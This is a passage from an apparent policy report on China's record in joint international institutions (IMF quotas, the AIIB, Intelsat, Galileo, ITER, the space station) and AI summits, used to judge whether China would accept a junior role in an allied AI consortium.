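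A US spending law passed in March 2026 left out the quota increase. Lawder and Shalal of Reuters reported that some Republicans think the deal favours China because it promises to rework the quotas later. The IMF then extended the deadline for consent to 15 November 2026 (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2026). In mid-October Bessent was still trying to get Congress to approve the increase.

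China supported the across-the-board increase but wants the next review to change the shares. At the IMF's meetings in Bangkok in October 2026, China's central bank governor, Pan Gongsheng, called for a new quota formula, a clear timetable and a meaningful adjustment of shares (TMTPost, *中国人民银行行长潘功胜出席第54届国际货币与金融委员会会议*). Bessent also wants a new formula, though Washington and Beijing are unlikely to want the same one. In April, the IMF (2026) published guiding principles for the review, under which shares should better reflect countries' economic weight but avoid "excessive change" in any single review. China's voting share would therefore probably rise slowly even with American support.

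China has kept contributing money in the meantime. Besides about $40 billion in quota, it has committed about $63 billion to the IMF in supplementary funds that bring it no votes. Its share of contributions to the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries rose from 0.10% in the round negotiated in 2007 to 3.84% in the 2021 round, with little or no effect on its votes.

China has received some senior posts. Since 2011 one of the IMF's deputy managing directors has by custom been a Chinese citizen, and in October 2026 Liao Min was proposed as the next, according to China Daily's *Liao Min proposed to succeed Li Bo as IMF deputy managing director* (2026). The Congressional Research Service also cites reports that Chinese officials exerted influence at the World Bank without using votes, by blocking a study that recommended reform of state-owned companies and pressing bank officials to improve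 China's rating in a major publication.

Beijing has shown at the IMF that it can put up with a vote well below its economic weight for decades. But that experience would make it wary of an AI body that offered a small vote now and a larger one later, because Congress may not approve the increase even when an American president supports it.

### A bank with a Chinese veto

Xi Jinping proposed the AIIB in October 2013. China supplied 30.34% of the bank's capital and received 26.06% of the votes, while India, the next-largest shareholder, supplied 8.52%, according to Global Trade Review's *AIIB launches with China behind the wheel*. The bank's most important decisions require the support of two-thirds of the members, who together hold three-quarters of the votes. China's share was just large enough to block them, the Center for Global Development noted. Beijing had copied the arrangement that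 gives the US its veto at the IMF.

The AIIB also favors founders over later members, as an allied consortium would. Founders receive extra votes, while later applicants need approval from a majority of the bank's governors representing a majority of the votes to join. Members from the region hold 75% of the voting power, however large the economies of members outside it.

In January 2017 the AIIB's president, Jin Liqun, suggested that China might give up its veto as new members joined, according to The Diplomat's *China-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank Set For Membership Expansion* (2017). In 2026 China still had 26.4% of the votes.

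The Obama administration lobbied its allies to stay out. Treasury officials raised concerns about how the bank would be run and how it would relate to the World Bank and other existing lenders. In March 2015 Britain announced it would join anyway, and Germany, France, Italy, Australia and South Korea soon did the same. The bank had 57 prospective founders, and the US and Japan were the most notable absentees, according to Dawn's *China to have veto power in AIIB*. The AIIB approved Canada and 12 other applicants in March 2017 (AIIB, 2017). Canada suspended its participation after the bank's Canadian communications director resigned in 2023 and alleged that the Chinese Communist Party dominated the organisation.

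Seven of the nine founders in MacAskill's AI project, all but the US and Japan, have therefore joined a bank in which China has a veto and they have few votes. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) puts Britain's share of the votes at around 3% and the Netherlands' at around 1%. It treats their membership as tentative evidence that Western allies would accept weighted voting in an AI project, but warns that lending institutions may be a special case. Their membership is also evidence that Washington cannot count on its allies to boycott a Chinese-led institution when they see an advantage in joining.

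The AIIB is a *parallel institution*, a new body that does similar work to an existing one but gives its founder more say. WAICO, the AI organisation China founded in Shanghai in 2026, is another. A parallel institution can cooperate with the older one, and the AIIB did so from the start. In April 2016 it signed an agreement with the World Bank to finance projects together. Six of the nine projects it approved that year had other international lenders, and four of those six involved the World Bank or its private-sector arm. Joint lending let a new bank with few staff start quickly and use the older banks' procedures. It also made the AIIB look much less like the threat American officials had described.

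China has accepted the same voting share as Japan in East Asia's regional crisis fund, which provides emergency money to its members. China (including Hong Kong) and Japan have each pledged $76.8 billion and each have 28.41% of the votes, according to AMRO's *Members and Voting Power* (2026). The fund is only a partial alternative to the IMF, because a country can draw most of its allowance only if it also has an IMF programme.

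### Did the stalled reform cause the bank?

Many observers believe that China built the AIIB because the US had blocked reform of the older institutions. In *Contested Multilateralism* (2014), the political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane offer a general theory that governments unhappy with one international institution may challenge it through another, either by moving the issue to an existing body or by creating a competitor. Jack Lew, then US Treasury secretary, told Congress in March 2015 that emerging economies were looking elsewhere because the US had stalled the IMF reform. Lew was trying to get the reform passed, so he had a reason to blame the delay.

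Phillip Lipscy's *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017) argues that dissatisfied members need a good outside option to get their way, and that some kinds of work offer better options than others. A rich government can open a development bank and find borrowers fairly easily. Rescuing countries from financial crises takes larger sums and works better when the main creditors act through one institution. The World Bank should therefore adjust to rising powers more readily than the IMF.

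China's voting shares fit this prediction only loosely. Its share at the World Bank has risen from 4.42% after the 2010 reform to 5.75%, largely through a capital increase that members agreed to in 2018, while its share at the IMF has barely changed since 2016. But China still has a slightly larger share at the IMF, which had earlier made the bigger adjustment.

The alternative explanation is that China wanted its own bank whatever happened in Washington. The AIIB began as a way to finance One Belt, One Road, Xi's programme of transport and trade links across Asia and beyond, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB)*. Two more percentage points of the vote at the IMF would not have helped China do this, because the IMF doesn't finance railways or ports. A larger vote at the World Bank would have helped somewhat, but no plausible reform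 would have let China block major decisions there.

The timing somewhat favors this explanation. A Chinese think tank had proposed an Asian infrastructure bank at the Boao Forum in April 2009, more than a year before the IMF's governors approved the reform that Congress then delayed. Xi adopted the idea in October 2013, nearly three years into the delay, so frustration may well have made it more urgent. But Congress's approval in December 2015 did not change Beijing's plans, and the AIIB opened on 16 January 2016, ten days before the IMF reform took effect. By then 57 countries had signed up to the bank and it would have been very hard to cancel, so the opening alone is weak evidence. China's veto at the AIIB is stronger evidence, because China kept it for the next ten years, after receiving the IMF votes it had been waiting for.

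A larger vote in an allied consortium would therefore probably not persuade China to give up an AI organisation of its own. China never had to make that choice in finance, because the IMF and the World Bank let their members open other banks. MacAskill's plan would let China keep a separate forum for AI diplomacy, but not a separate frontier training programme. A small vote would be much riskier for China under this plan than it has been at the IMF, because China would have given up its main alternative.

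## Joint technology projects, from Intelsat to the space station

An allied AI consortium would build a technology with military uses and try to stay ahead of everyone outside it, so its closest precedents are projects in which several governments built something strategic together, rather than lenders such as the IMF and the AIIB. China bought a small share of the satellite network Intelsat and paid for limited access to Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system. It has the same share as the US in the fusion project ITER, but the partners in the International Space Station (ISS) never offered it a place.

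### Intelsat's two sets of terms

MacAskill modelled his AI project on Intelsat, and the resemblance is strongest in Intelsat's early voting rules. The US, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat in 1964 under an interim agreement. They allocated votes by each country's expected use of the satellites, which they estimated from telephone traffic. As Forethought points out, they also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American figure because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

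The US started with 60.1% of the votes, by Forethought's figures. Countries that joined later could hold at most 17% between them, and every founder gave up votes in proportion to make room. This kept the US above 50.5%. (The figures don't quite fit together, because losing 17% of 60.1 would leave the US with 49.9%. A starting share of 61%, which other histories give, would leave 50.6%.)

In Intelsat, fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together held only 8.5%, so at least one European country had to agree. But if members had not agreed on a budget, contract or launch after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, and the US could go ahead with the support of those three countries alone. An American company, COMSAT, also managed the whole system.

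European governments considered threatening to build a rival network, but realised they lacked the technology and took the best deal they could get. They accepted American control in return for a commitment to negotiate permanent terms later. Those terms took effect in February 1973 and are published in the United Nations Treaty Series as the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971).

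| | Intelsat, 1964 | Intelsat, 1973 | MacAskill's AI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| American votes | 60.1%, never below 50.5% | At most 40% | 52% or 57.8% |
| Most that later members can buy or earn | 17% | No special limit | 23% |
| Basis for votes | Expected use | Actual use | Shares held |
| Can the US block a major decision alone? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can members build their own system? | No | Yes, after a review | Only below the training ceiling, or with approval |

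The 1973 rules, written for a board that was meant to have about twenty governors, allowed it to decide an important question without unanimity in two ways. A proposal could pass with the support of four or more governors who together held two-thirds of the votes, or with the support of all but three governors, whatever their votes. With 40% of the votes, the US could block the first route alone, but it needed three other governors to block the second. The rules divided any American share above 40% equally among the other governors. If the US had accounted for half the traffic on a board of twenty, each of the others would have gained about half a percentage point.

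In nine years, the US went from a guaranteed majority at Intelsat to having no veto. This is encouraging for any country that MacAskill's draft would ask to accept interim terms and wait for better ones. By contrast, Congress held up a much smaller change at the IMF for five years. But Intelsat's other members had unusual leverage, because a global satellite network needs ground stations in many countries, which Washington couldn't build without permission. The US also wanted developing countries to join, since it had set up the network largely to win their goodwill during the Cold War.

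### China joins after Taiwan leaves

Taiwan, officially the Republic of China, joined Intelsat's permanent agreement before Beijing did. It completed its membership on 25 February 1972, while President Richard Nixon was visiting the People's Republic and four months after the UN had given Beijing the Chinese seat. On 10 September 1976 Taipei notified Washington that it was withdrawing, and it left Intelsat on 10 December.

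Chinese representatives held talks on joining the following spring, and *China aktuell*'s list of agreements includes minutes of the talks dated 2 May (China aktuell (1977)). The People's Republic became a member on 16 August 1977. Taiwan no longer had a place by then, so Beijing joined as a new member instead of taking over Taiwan's place, as it later did at the IMF and the World Bank. Any country in the International Telecommunication Union could sign the membership agreement. No member could have vetoed China's application, whereas under MacAskill's draft two-thirds of the votes can keep a country out.

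Beijing still attached a declaration about Taiwan to the treaty. In it, Beijing called the signatures of the "Chiang clique" (Taiwan's Nationalist government) "illegal and null and void" (Overheid.nl Treaty Database, the Dutch government's treaty record, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*), but did not object to the voting rules.

China did not need to join Intelsat to use its satellites. According to COMSAT's magazine *Pathways* (1977), China had used them since 1972 and by 1977 had two ground stations near Beijing and one near Shanghai. Intelsat's rules promised service to all parts of the world without discrimination and set the same rate for every user of the same kind of service. Membership added a vote, a return on China's investment and a chance to influence what Intelsat built next.

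The magazine gives no figure for China's share of the investment when it joined, but it must have been tiny. Each member's share matched its portion of total use, with a minimum of 0.05%, and China had 23 full-time circuits. By 1988 China was represented on the board, though Britain alone held almost 14%of the investment.

China therefore accepted a very small weighted vote in an organisation that Americans had designed and still managed. It gave up little by joining, however. China had no communications satellite of its own until 1984, and members could build separate systems. The members' assembly reviewed those plans but could only make recommendations. Intelsat did not provide its separate and specialised services for military purposes. China joined under the 1973 terms, so its membership is not evidence that it would have accepted the American majority of 1964.

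The Soviet alternative, Intersputnik, began in 1971 and remained far smaller than Intelsat. China was on very bad terms with Moscow and did not join. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat until 1991, and Poland, Hungary and Bulgaria joined later. Communist governments evidently disagreed about whether a US-led network was acceptable, and in the 1970s Beijing was among those more willing to join.

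### A paying partner in Galileo

Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, is the clearest test of a junior stake in a security-sensitive project. Satellite navigation guides missiles as well as ships, phones and farm machinery. Europe wanted its own system because the American military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS) and gave no guarantee of uninterrupted service (Taipei Times, 2005). China had at least as much reason to worry about depending on GPS.

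Formal negotiations between the European Union and China began on 28 March 2003 and produced a draft agreement by 18 September, after only two rounds of talks. The two sides planned to sign it at their summit on 30 October. According to Times Higher Education's *GALILEO*, the EU's transport commissioner, Loyola de Palacio, said the deal would make possible a Chinese stake of about €200 million and a place in the Galileo Joint Undertaking, which managed the system's development.

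China was the first country outside the EU to join the Galileo satellite navigation project. By FlightGlobal's figures, the €200 million it pledged was about 6% of the project's expected cost of €3.5 billion. China committed €70 million to the first phase, including a €5 million entrance fee, and the other €130 million to later work. It is very doubtful that China paid the full amount, because its role shrank before most of the later work began, but the pledge is often quoted as though it had.

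Even the first €70 million was a smaller sacrifice than it looks. China's National Remote Sensing Centre chose Chinese institutes and companies to do the work, and gave a contract to a holding company owned by state aerospace and electronics groups, so much of the money paid Chinese engineers to learn about satellite navigation. In July 2005 China received its first three Galileo contracts, one of them to improve communication and navigation for its fishing fleet. Rainer Grohe, who ran the joint undertaking, called them "just the first".

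The European negotiators withheld the parts of Galileo that mattered most to armed forces. Galileo was to broadcast an ordinary civilian signal and an encrypted one, the Public Regulated Service, which resists local jamming and was meant for Europe's police and military. The Council of the European Union's text of the agreement covered research, manufacturing, training, trade and technical standards. China would need a separate agreement for access to the encrypted service, the system's security features, its critical controls or classified information, but Carstens reported that EU officials said China would not get the encrypted service.

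Beijing signed even though it knew that it was paying for second-tier access to a system with military value, and that Europeans would hold the controls. This is good evidence that Chinese leaders will accept openly inferior technical rights in a strategic project when they expect to learn something from it. However, nobody asked China to stop work on its own system, and it continued that work.

### BeiDou

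China had launched the first satellites of its own navigation system, BeiDou, in 2000. In the preamble to the Galileo agreement, which the UK Government has published, the two sides recognised the "advanced state" of China's satellite navigation, "notably the Beidou programme". In 2004, the year after the deal, China began building BeiDou-2, a much more ambitious version.

Meanwhile, China's position in Galileo got worse. The joint undertaking closed at the end of 2006, and the EU agency that took over gave China no seat. The companies that were supposed to build and run the system had fallen out, and only public money could save the project. EU governments paid for the rest, and Galileo changed from a partly commercial project that needed investors into European public infrastructure. Chinese companies were poorly placed to win contracts to build it.

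Politics had also shifted since Europe invited China in 2003, when the invasion of Iraq had badly strained Europe's relations with Washington. According to *EU-China Partnership on the Galileo Satellite System*, those relations slowly recovered over the next four years, while the partnership with China became a mixture of common and conflicting interests. China's rights in Galileo depended on how well Europe got on with the United States, and a junior partner has little protection against this kind of change.

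According to Inside GNSS's *Brussels View*, someone at a later industry event pressed Gongling Sun, who represented the China Academy of Space Technology in Europe, about what had happened. Sun replied, "We were invited, and then we were uninvited," and added that the Chinese kept quiet and kept going.

By 2009 Galileo was behind schedule and BeiDou-2 was advancing quickly. China had also announced that it would transmit on the frequencies Europe wanted for Galileo's encrypted service, from which Europe had excluded China. When two military signals share a band, neither side can easily jam the other's without harming its own. Europe had been able to decide what China could use inside Galileo, but once China had its own satellites, Europe had to negotiate with it over radio spectrum.

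BeiDou began regional service in 2012 and completed its global network in 2020. Galileo, which Europe had expected to finish in 2008, began its first services in December 2016.

BeiDou-2 was already under way two years before China lost its seat, when Galileo contracts were still arriving, so the dates don't fit well with the idea that China built its own system because Europe pushed it out. But Europe had refused China access to the encrypted service from the start, and this may have convinced Chinese planners that Galileo would never meet their military needs.

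Better terms probably would not have changed the decision, since Europeans could still have switched off an encrypted European signal.

China seems to have treated Galileo as a chance to learn and a backup in case BeiDou failed. MacAskill's training ceiling would rule out that approach.

### ITER, where China and the US have equal shares

ITER is an experimental reactor under construction in southern France. It is meant to show that nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun, can release far more energy than it takes to heat the fuel. The members are the EU, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the US. They signed the founding agreement in November 2006.

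The EU hosts the ITER fusion reactor and pays five-elevenths of the construction cost, or about 45%. China and the other five members each pay one-eleventh, about 9%. Votes are weighted in roughly the same proportions, so Europe has about five times as many as China or the US. But the most important decisions need unanimity, so China can block changes to the budget or cost shares, the choice of director-general, the admission of new members and amendments to the agreement.

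When China entered the negotiations over the ITER fusion reactor in 2003, the design was largely complete. The Soviet Union, the US, Europe and Japan had started it in the 1980s. But China joined in time to help negotiate the treaty, including the rules on who would own the results. An AI consortium that wrote its charter before inviting China would not give it the same chance to negotiate the rules.

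ITER's members contribute mostly by making parts. This makes the project slow and expensive to manage, because components from different continents must fit together precisely, but each member's manufacturers learn to make difficult components. China's contributions include superconducting cable, power supplies and sections of the reactor's inner wall. A Chinese-led consortium also won a contract in 2019 to help assemble the core of the machine.

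An ITER member with a 9% share has the same rights to the project's results as one with 45%. When a member's work for ITER produces an invention, the others get a free licence to use it in publicly funded fusion research. Companies keep more control over confidential know-how they already had. A member can therefore read another's results and still be unable to manufacture the parts involved, which gives each country a reason to keep its own laboratories.

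China has built its own fusion reactors while taking part in ITER, the international reactor project in France. Its EAST reactor in Hefei has run experiments since 2006, and it is building a larger one nearby, called BEST, with completion planned for 2027. Under the schedule that ITER's managers proposed in 2024, the reactor in France would start research in 2034. China also joined an international project in satellite navigation while building its own system, but in fusion, ITER's members expected one another to build at home.

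The United States was the less reliable partner in the early years. Congress cut the American contribution to almost nothing in the 2008 budget, barely a year after the agreement was signed.

ITER shows that the US will sometimes share an advanced technology project with China as an equal. But its equal shares are less relevant to AI than they seem. Commercial fusion power was decades away in 2006, so no member was giving up a lead worth much money, and the reactor has little military use. The negotiations over access would presumably have gone very differently if one member had expected to dominate the world's electricity supply within five years.

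### The space station that made no offer

The International Space Station has five partners: the US, Russia, Canada, Japan and a group of European countries. They signed its main agreement in January 1998, and the first module was launched that November. NASA, the American space agency, leads the project. Outside the Russian section, each partner's research time roughly matches its contribution, which gives the US about 77%, Japan 13%, Europe 8% and Canada 2%. Junior membership was therefore normal on the station, and several rich countries considered it worthwhile.

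Chinese officials said several times that they would like to join the International Space Station. In October 2007 Li Xueyong, a vice-minister of science and technology, said publicly that China hoped to become a partner. He did not say how much China would pay, what share it wanted or which American rules it would accept, and the US never gave Beijing a reason to work out those terms.

American opponents of cooperation had several objections. Rockets and missiles use much of the same technology, and a congressional inquiry in 1999 had accused China of stealing American missile and nuclear secrets. China's military runs its astronaut programme. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own old satellites with a missile, which left thousands of pieces of debris in orbit. Representative Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican, also objected to China's human rights record.

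The security objections were serious, but they only partly explain why Washington treated China differently from Russia. Russia had thousands of nuclear warheads and the world's most experienced space station engineers. In 1993 the US invited it to become a partner in the station, partly to keep those engineers from selling their skills to countries that wanted missiles. Washington also pressed Moscow to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime's guidelines and to limit a sale of rocket technology to India. It used a place on the station as a reward for restraint, much as it used satellite launches with China in 2000, but it never offered China a place.

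### The Wolf Amendment

Congress wrote the exclusion into law in NASA's 2011 spending legislation. The provision, known as the Wolf Amendment, bars NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from spending money to "collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China" or with a Chinese-owned company, according to Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment*. It also bars them from paying to host official Chinese visitors at NASA sites. The agencies can avoid the ban by going to Congress first, but Payload reports that the law has stalled cooperation.

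There have been small exceptions. In 2019, NASA exchanged some data with China about a Chinese lunar probe's landing site. It later allowed NASA-funded American researchers to apply for rock samples that China had brought back from the Moon, and in 2025 China agreed to lend some to Brown University and Stony Brook University.

The amendment is very probably still in force. It is a condition on each year's funding, so it lapses unless Congress renews it, as it has routinely done since 2011. Temporary funding laws normally also keep existing conditions in place.

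The amendment's wording matters for AI because it covers the White House science office, which also works on AI policy. The ban covers bilateral dealings, so it would not obviously stop the office from working with China in a multilateral body. But someone would first have to negotiate China's entry, and it could be illegal for the office to take part without prior steps in Congress. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the science office had broken the law by taking part in meetings with Chinese officials. The Justice Department argued that Congress could not restrict the president's diplomacy in this way. The State Department, which the amendment does not cover, could lead the talks instead.

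### Tiangong and the Moon

China launched the core of its own space station, Tiangong, in April 2021 and added two laboratory modules in 2022. Crews have lived aboard continuously since June of that year. The three modules weigh about a sixth as much as the International Space Station, but they give China a permanent laboratory that no other government can exclude it from.

China now has its own space station, Tiangong, and chooses which foreign partners to invite. In 2019 it and the UN's space office selected nine experiments for the station from institutions in 17 countries. In February 2025 it agreed to train Pakistani astronauts for a flight to Tiangong. The European Space Agency had sent astronauts to train with Chinese crews in 2017, but its director said in 2023 that it had neither the money nor the political approval to send anyone to Tiangong. If NASA and its partners retire the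 International Space Station around 2030, as planned, and no commercial replacement is ready, Tiangong could be the only space station in orbit.

The same division now extends to lunar exploration. The US and seven other countries launched the Artemis Accords in 2020, a set of non-binding principles for exploring space, and about sixty countries had signed by early 2026. China and Russia announced their own International Lunar Research Station in 2021 and have attracted about a dozen other countries, including Pakistan, Egypt and South Africa. Thailand and Senegal have signed up to both, so smaller countries don't always have to choose.

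NASA sent four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026 on its Artemis II mission. The US aims to land a crew in 2028, and China aims to do so by 2030. China is already the only country to have brought back samples from the far side of the Moon. China and Russia wrote the plans for their lunar station, and other governments joined afterwards. Beijing evidently doesn't object to governments joining a project after its terms are set, at least when Beijing helps set them.

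### Would China have built its own station anyway?

Nobody offered China junior membership in the space station, so the case doesn't show whether it would have accepted. It does show that China can build a very difficult technology mostly on its own after the US has shut it out. China had some help from Russia, which sold it spacecraft technology in the 1990s and trained two of its astronauts. But the work took thirty years, far longer than an AI consortium would hope to keep its lead.

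The chronology weakens a common criticism of the Wolf Amendment, that excluding China sped up its space programme by leaving it no alternative and making a Chinese station a matter of national pride.

| Date | China's own programme | China and the International Space Station |
|---|---|---|
| September 1992 | Leaders approve a three-stage plan that ends with a space station | The partnership with Russia does not yet exist |
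| January 1998 | Work on a crewed spacecraft continues | The partners sign their agreement without China |
| October 2003 | China sends its first astronaut into orbit | No offer |
| October 2007 | Preparations for a small test laboratory continue | Li says China hopes to join |
| September 2010 | The government approves the full station, for about 2020 | No offer |
| April 2011 | The test laboratory is nearly ready | Congress passes the Wolf Amendment |
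| September 2011 | China launches the laboratory, Tiangong-1 | The ban is in force |
| Late 2022 | China completes Tiangong | The ban is in force |

China planned a station before the exclusion and approved the final version before the Wolf Amendment became law. Tiangong was finished about two years late, partly because the rocket that would carry its modules failed in 2017. The schedule shows little sign that the amendment sped up the work.

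China might not have built its own station if Washington had offered it a place on the international one. Russia had planned its own station, Mir-2, but put the hardware for it into the international project once it joined. Europe and Japan built laboratories for the shared station and never launched stations of their own. Joining can therefore change what a country builds. Russia was desperately short of money in 1993, which made the offer hard to refuse, whereas China's economy was growing fast in the late 1990s. But China had not yet flown an astronaut, and a serious offer at that time might have turned part of its programme into a module on the international station.

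By 2010 there was little chance left that China would accept a small share of the ageing American-led space station instead of building its own, because it had the money, the engineers and an approved design. It might still have done both, as it joined international projects while running its own in fusion and, for a few years, in satellite navigation.

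## China in AI forums and talks led by others

Other governments have invited China to most of the big AI summits since 2023, whereas Washington never offered it a place on the space station. China has usually attended, and it has signed about half of the main texts from these summits and related American efforts. None of those texts is legally binding or creates a body with votes. They show which subjects China will discuss in forums led by others, but give only indirect evidence of which duties it would accept.

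### Ten texts in three years

The military entries for The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña come from REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea started.

| Date | Text | Led by | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Military AI call to action, The Hague | Netherlands, South Korea | Signed | Signed |
| February 2023, revised that November | Political declaration on military AI | United States | Has not endorsed it | Wrote it |
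| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | United Kingdom | Signed | Signed |
| March 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | United States | Co-sponsored it | Proposed it |
| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration, by leaders | South Korea, United Kingdom | Not in the group | Signed |
| May 2024 | Seoul statement, by ministers | South Korea, United Kingdom | Attended, did not sign | Signed |
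| September 2024 | Military AI blueprint, Seoul | South Korea, Netherlands and others | Attended, did not sign | Signed |
| February 2025 | Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | France, India | Signed | Refused |
| February 2026 | Military AI document, A Coruña | Spain | Attended, did not sign | Attended, did not sign |
| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | India | Signed | Signed |

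Britain invited China to the Bletchley summit over the objections of some British politicians. Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice-minister of science and technology, told the summit that countries had equal rights to develop and use AI "regardless of their size and scale". China then joined 27 other countries and the EU in a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. On the second day, a smaller group that did not include China agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release. The group consisted of the EU and ten countries: the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France, Germany and Italy.

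The same ten countries and the EU made up the leaders' meeting at the Seoul summit six months later. China attended only the ministers' session, where 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out shared thresholds for severe risks from frontier models. China did not sign the statement and gave no public reason. It may have disliked that the statement built on a leaders' declaration it had no part in, or worried that the thresholds could later become limits. One Chinese company, Zhipu (now Z.ai), was among the first sixteen to sign separate voluntary safety commitments in Seoul, so the government evidently did not object to every promise made there.

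At the Paris summit, China signed a statement that the US and the UK did not. Vice President JD Vance attacked heavy regulation there and warned against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments. Britain complained that the statement was vague on global governance and did too little on national security. The statement stressed wide access to AI and narrower gaps between rich and poor countries, which gave China less to object to. A year later in New Delhi, nearly ninety countries and organisations, including China, the US and the UK, supported a voluntary declaration.

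The UN resolution is the best example of China accepting a text drafted by the United States. The United States proposed it but negotiated the wording with other members, including China, before the General Assembly adopted it without a vote. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it. It covers only civilian AI and imposes no legal duties.

Beijing has been much more cautious about military AI. It signed the 2023 call to action in The Hague, which consisted mostly of general principles. The 2024 blueprint in Seoul was more detailed and included keeping humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons. China sent a delegation but did not endorse it. Asked about this, its foreign ministry gave no reason, saying only that China had explained its principles there and would stay open and constructive.

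Yet two months later, in Lima, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so that principle alone can't have been the obstacle. Beijing may have objected to other parts of the blueprint, or preferred to make the commitment directly with Washington as one of two nuclear powers. At A Coruña in 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the US didn't sign either, so China's decision not to sign is harder to attribute to its view of Western rule-making.

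The American declaration on military AI is the closest in form to an offer from an allied consortium. The United States wrote it, nearly sixty countries endorsed it, and China could only accept or reject the finished text. But endorsement brings no chips, money or votes, so China's refusal is weak evidence of how it would respond to an offer with large benefits.

### Two groups without China

The network of government AI safety institutes grew out of the Seoul leaders' meeting and first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the US as chair. Its founding members were the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France, Kenya and the EU. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members compare methods for testing advanced models and have run joint tests, but they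 do not build models together or hold weighted votes.

All nine founders in MacAskill's plan except New Zealand are already represented in the network, the Netherlands and Germany through the EU. If allied governments founded a consortium, they would probably draw on the network's working habits, in which China has no part. There is no public sign that the members have invited China. They could do so without giving up much, because they can exchange testing methods without handing over a model. However, a method for testing whether a model can help build a weapon can itself be sensitive.

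The US State Department launched Pax Silica, a supply-chain coalition, in December 2025 with partners including Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia. The UAE, Qatar and India joined early in 2026. The partners want secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI, and they worry largely about China's hold on mineral processing, so inviting China would defeat the purpose. Chinese officials have responded mostly with general calls for open and stable supply chains, and Beijing's complaint about "exclusive governing clubs" in its June 2026 white paper fits Pax Silica well.

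Exclusion has also affected how each side sees the other's institutions. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that some people in Washington saw WAICO, China's new AI organisation in Shanghai, as a response to Pax Silica. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks this has strengthened the impression that the two countries are competing to govern AI through rival bodies.

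### An institute for meeting other institutes

China has set up a counterpart to the safety institutes even though it is outside their network. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) held its launch alongside the Paris summit in February 2025. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) concluded in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China in international discussions, including those with other institutes. They drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

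The American and British institutes began as new government bodies that test companies' models. CnAISDA is a coalition of existing Chinese organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research groups under the industry ministry. Some members test models for dangerous abilities, such as giving advice on making hazardous chemicals, but in mid-2025 the association itself did not, and it had no new powers over Chinese companies. Its listed address and phone number were at Tsinghua.

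Its English name puts "safety" before "development" and ends in "association", while its Chinese name reverses that order and ends in "research network". The difference fits a body that presents itself to foreigners as a safety institute while the government's priority at home remains growth.

Still, CnAISDA includes influential people, such as Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award (the highest prize in computer science), and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Several of its experts have publicly warned about catastrophic risks from AI. Singer and colleagues trace its origins partly to the Bletchley summit, where the presence of senior Chinese figures helped make AI safety a respectable policy subject in China. Johnston found similar socialisation in arms control. If Britain had left China out of the summit, Chinese scientists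 who worried about these risks would have found it harder to win support.

They think the government was probably attracted more by a role in global discussions than by fear of catastrophe. Whichever motive mattered more, CnAISDA is decent evidence that Beijing wants to take part in those discussions. Beijing was willing to use a Western model to do so, outside the UN bodies it usually prefers. But creating a delegation required little commitment, because CnAISDA lets China send someone to a meeting of testers without obliging any Chinese company to submit to a test.

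### From Geneva to the trade talks

Biden and Xi agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI. Officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American team came from the White House and the State Department, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese side. The US said it raised the misuse of AI, including by China. China said it protested against American restrictions on its AI industry and argued for the UN as the main channel for governing AI. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for a second meeting.

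The talks lapsed for more than two years. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). By July, officials were planning talks for September that would be the first on AI under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), which cited Reuters.

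Trade negotiators led the talks this time. An analysis from Fudan University contrasts this with Geneva, where diplomats and technology officials led. The trade teams meet often and already know each other. Fudan's analysts also expected the change to shift the AI talks towards trade-related subjects such as export controls. That could help China, since it wants chips from Washington more than anything else and trade negotiators can offer something in exchange for them. The change also ties AI safety to tariff disputes.

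The arrangement has one legal convenience for Washington. Bessent leads the American side, and the Wolf Amendment does not cover the Treasury.

Chinese and US teams held what the Chinese commerce ministry called their first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism shortly before Xi's state visit in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in November. The aims included a common understanding of major risks such as runaway AI agents, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026).

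### One agreement, two names

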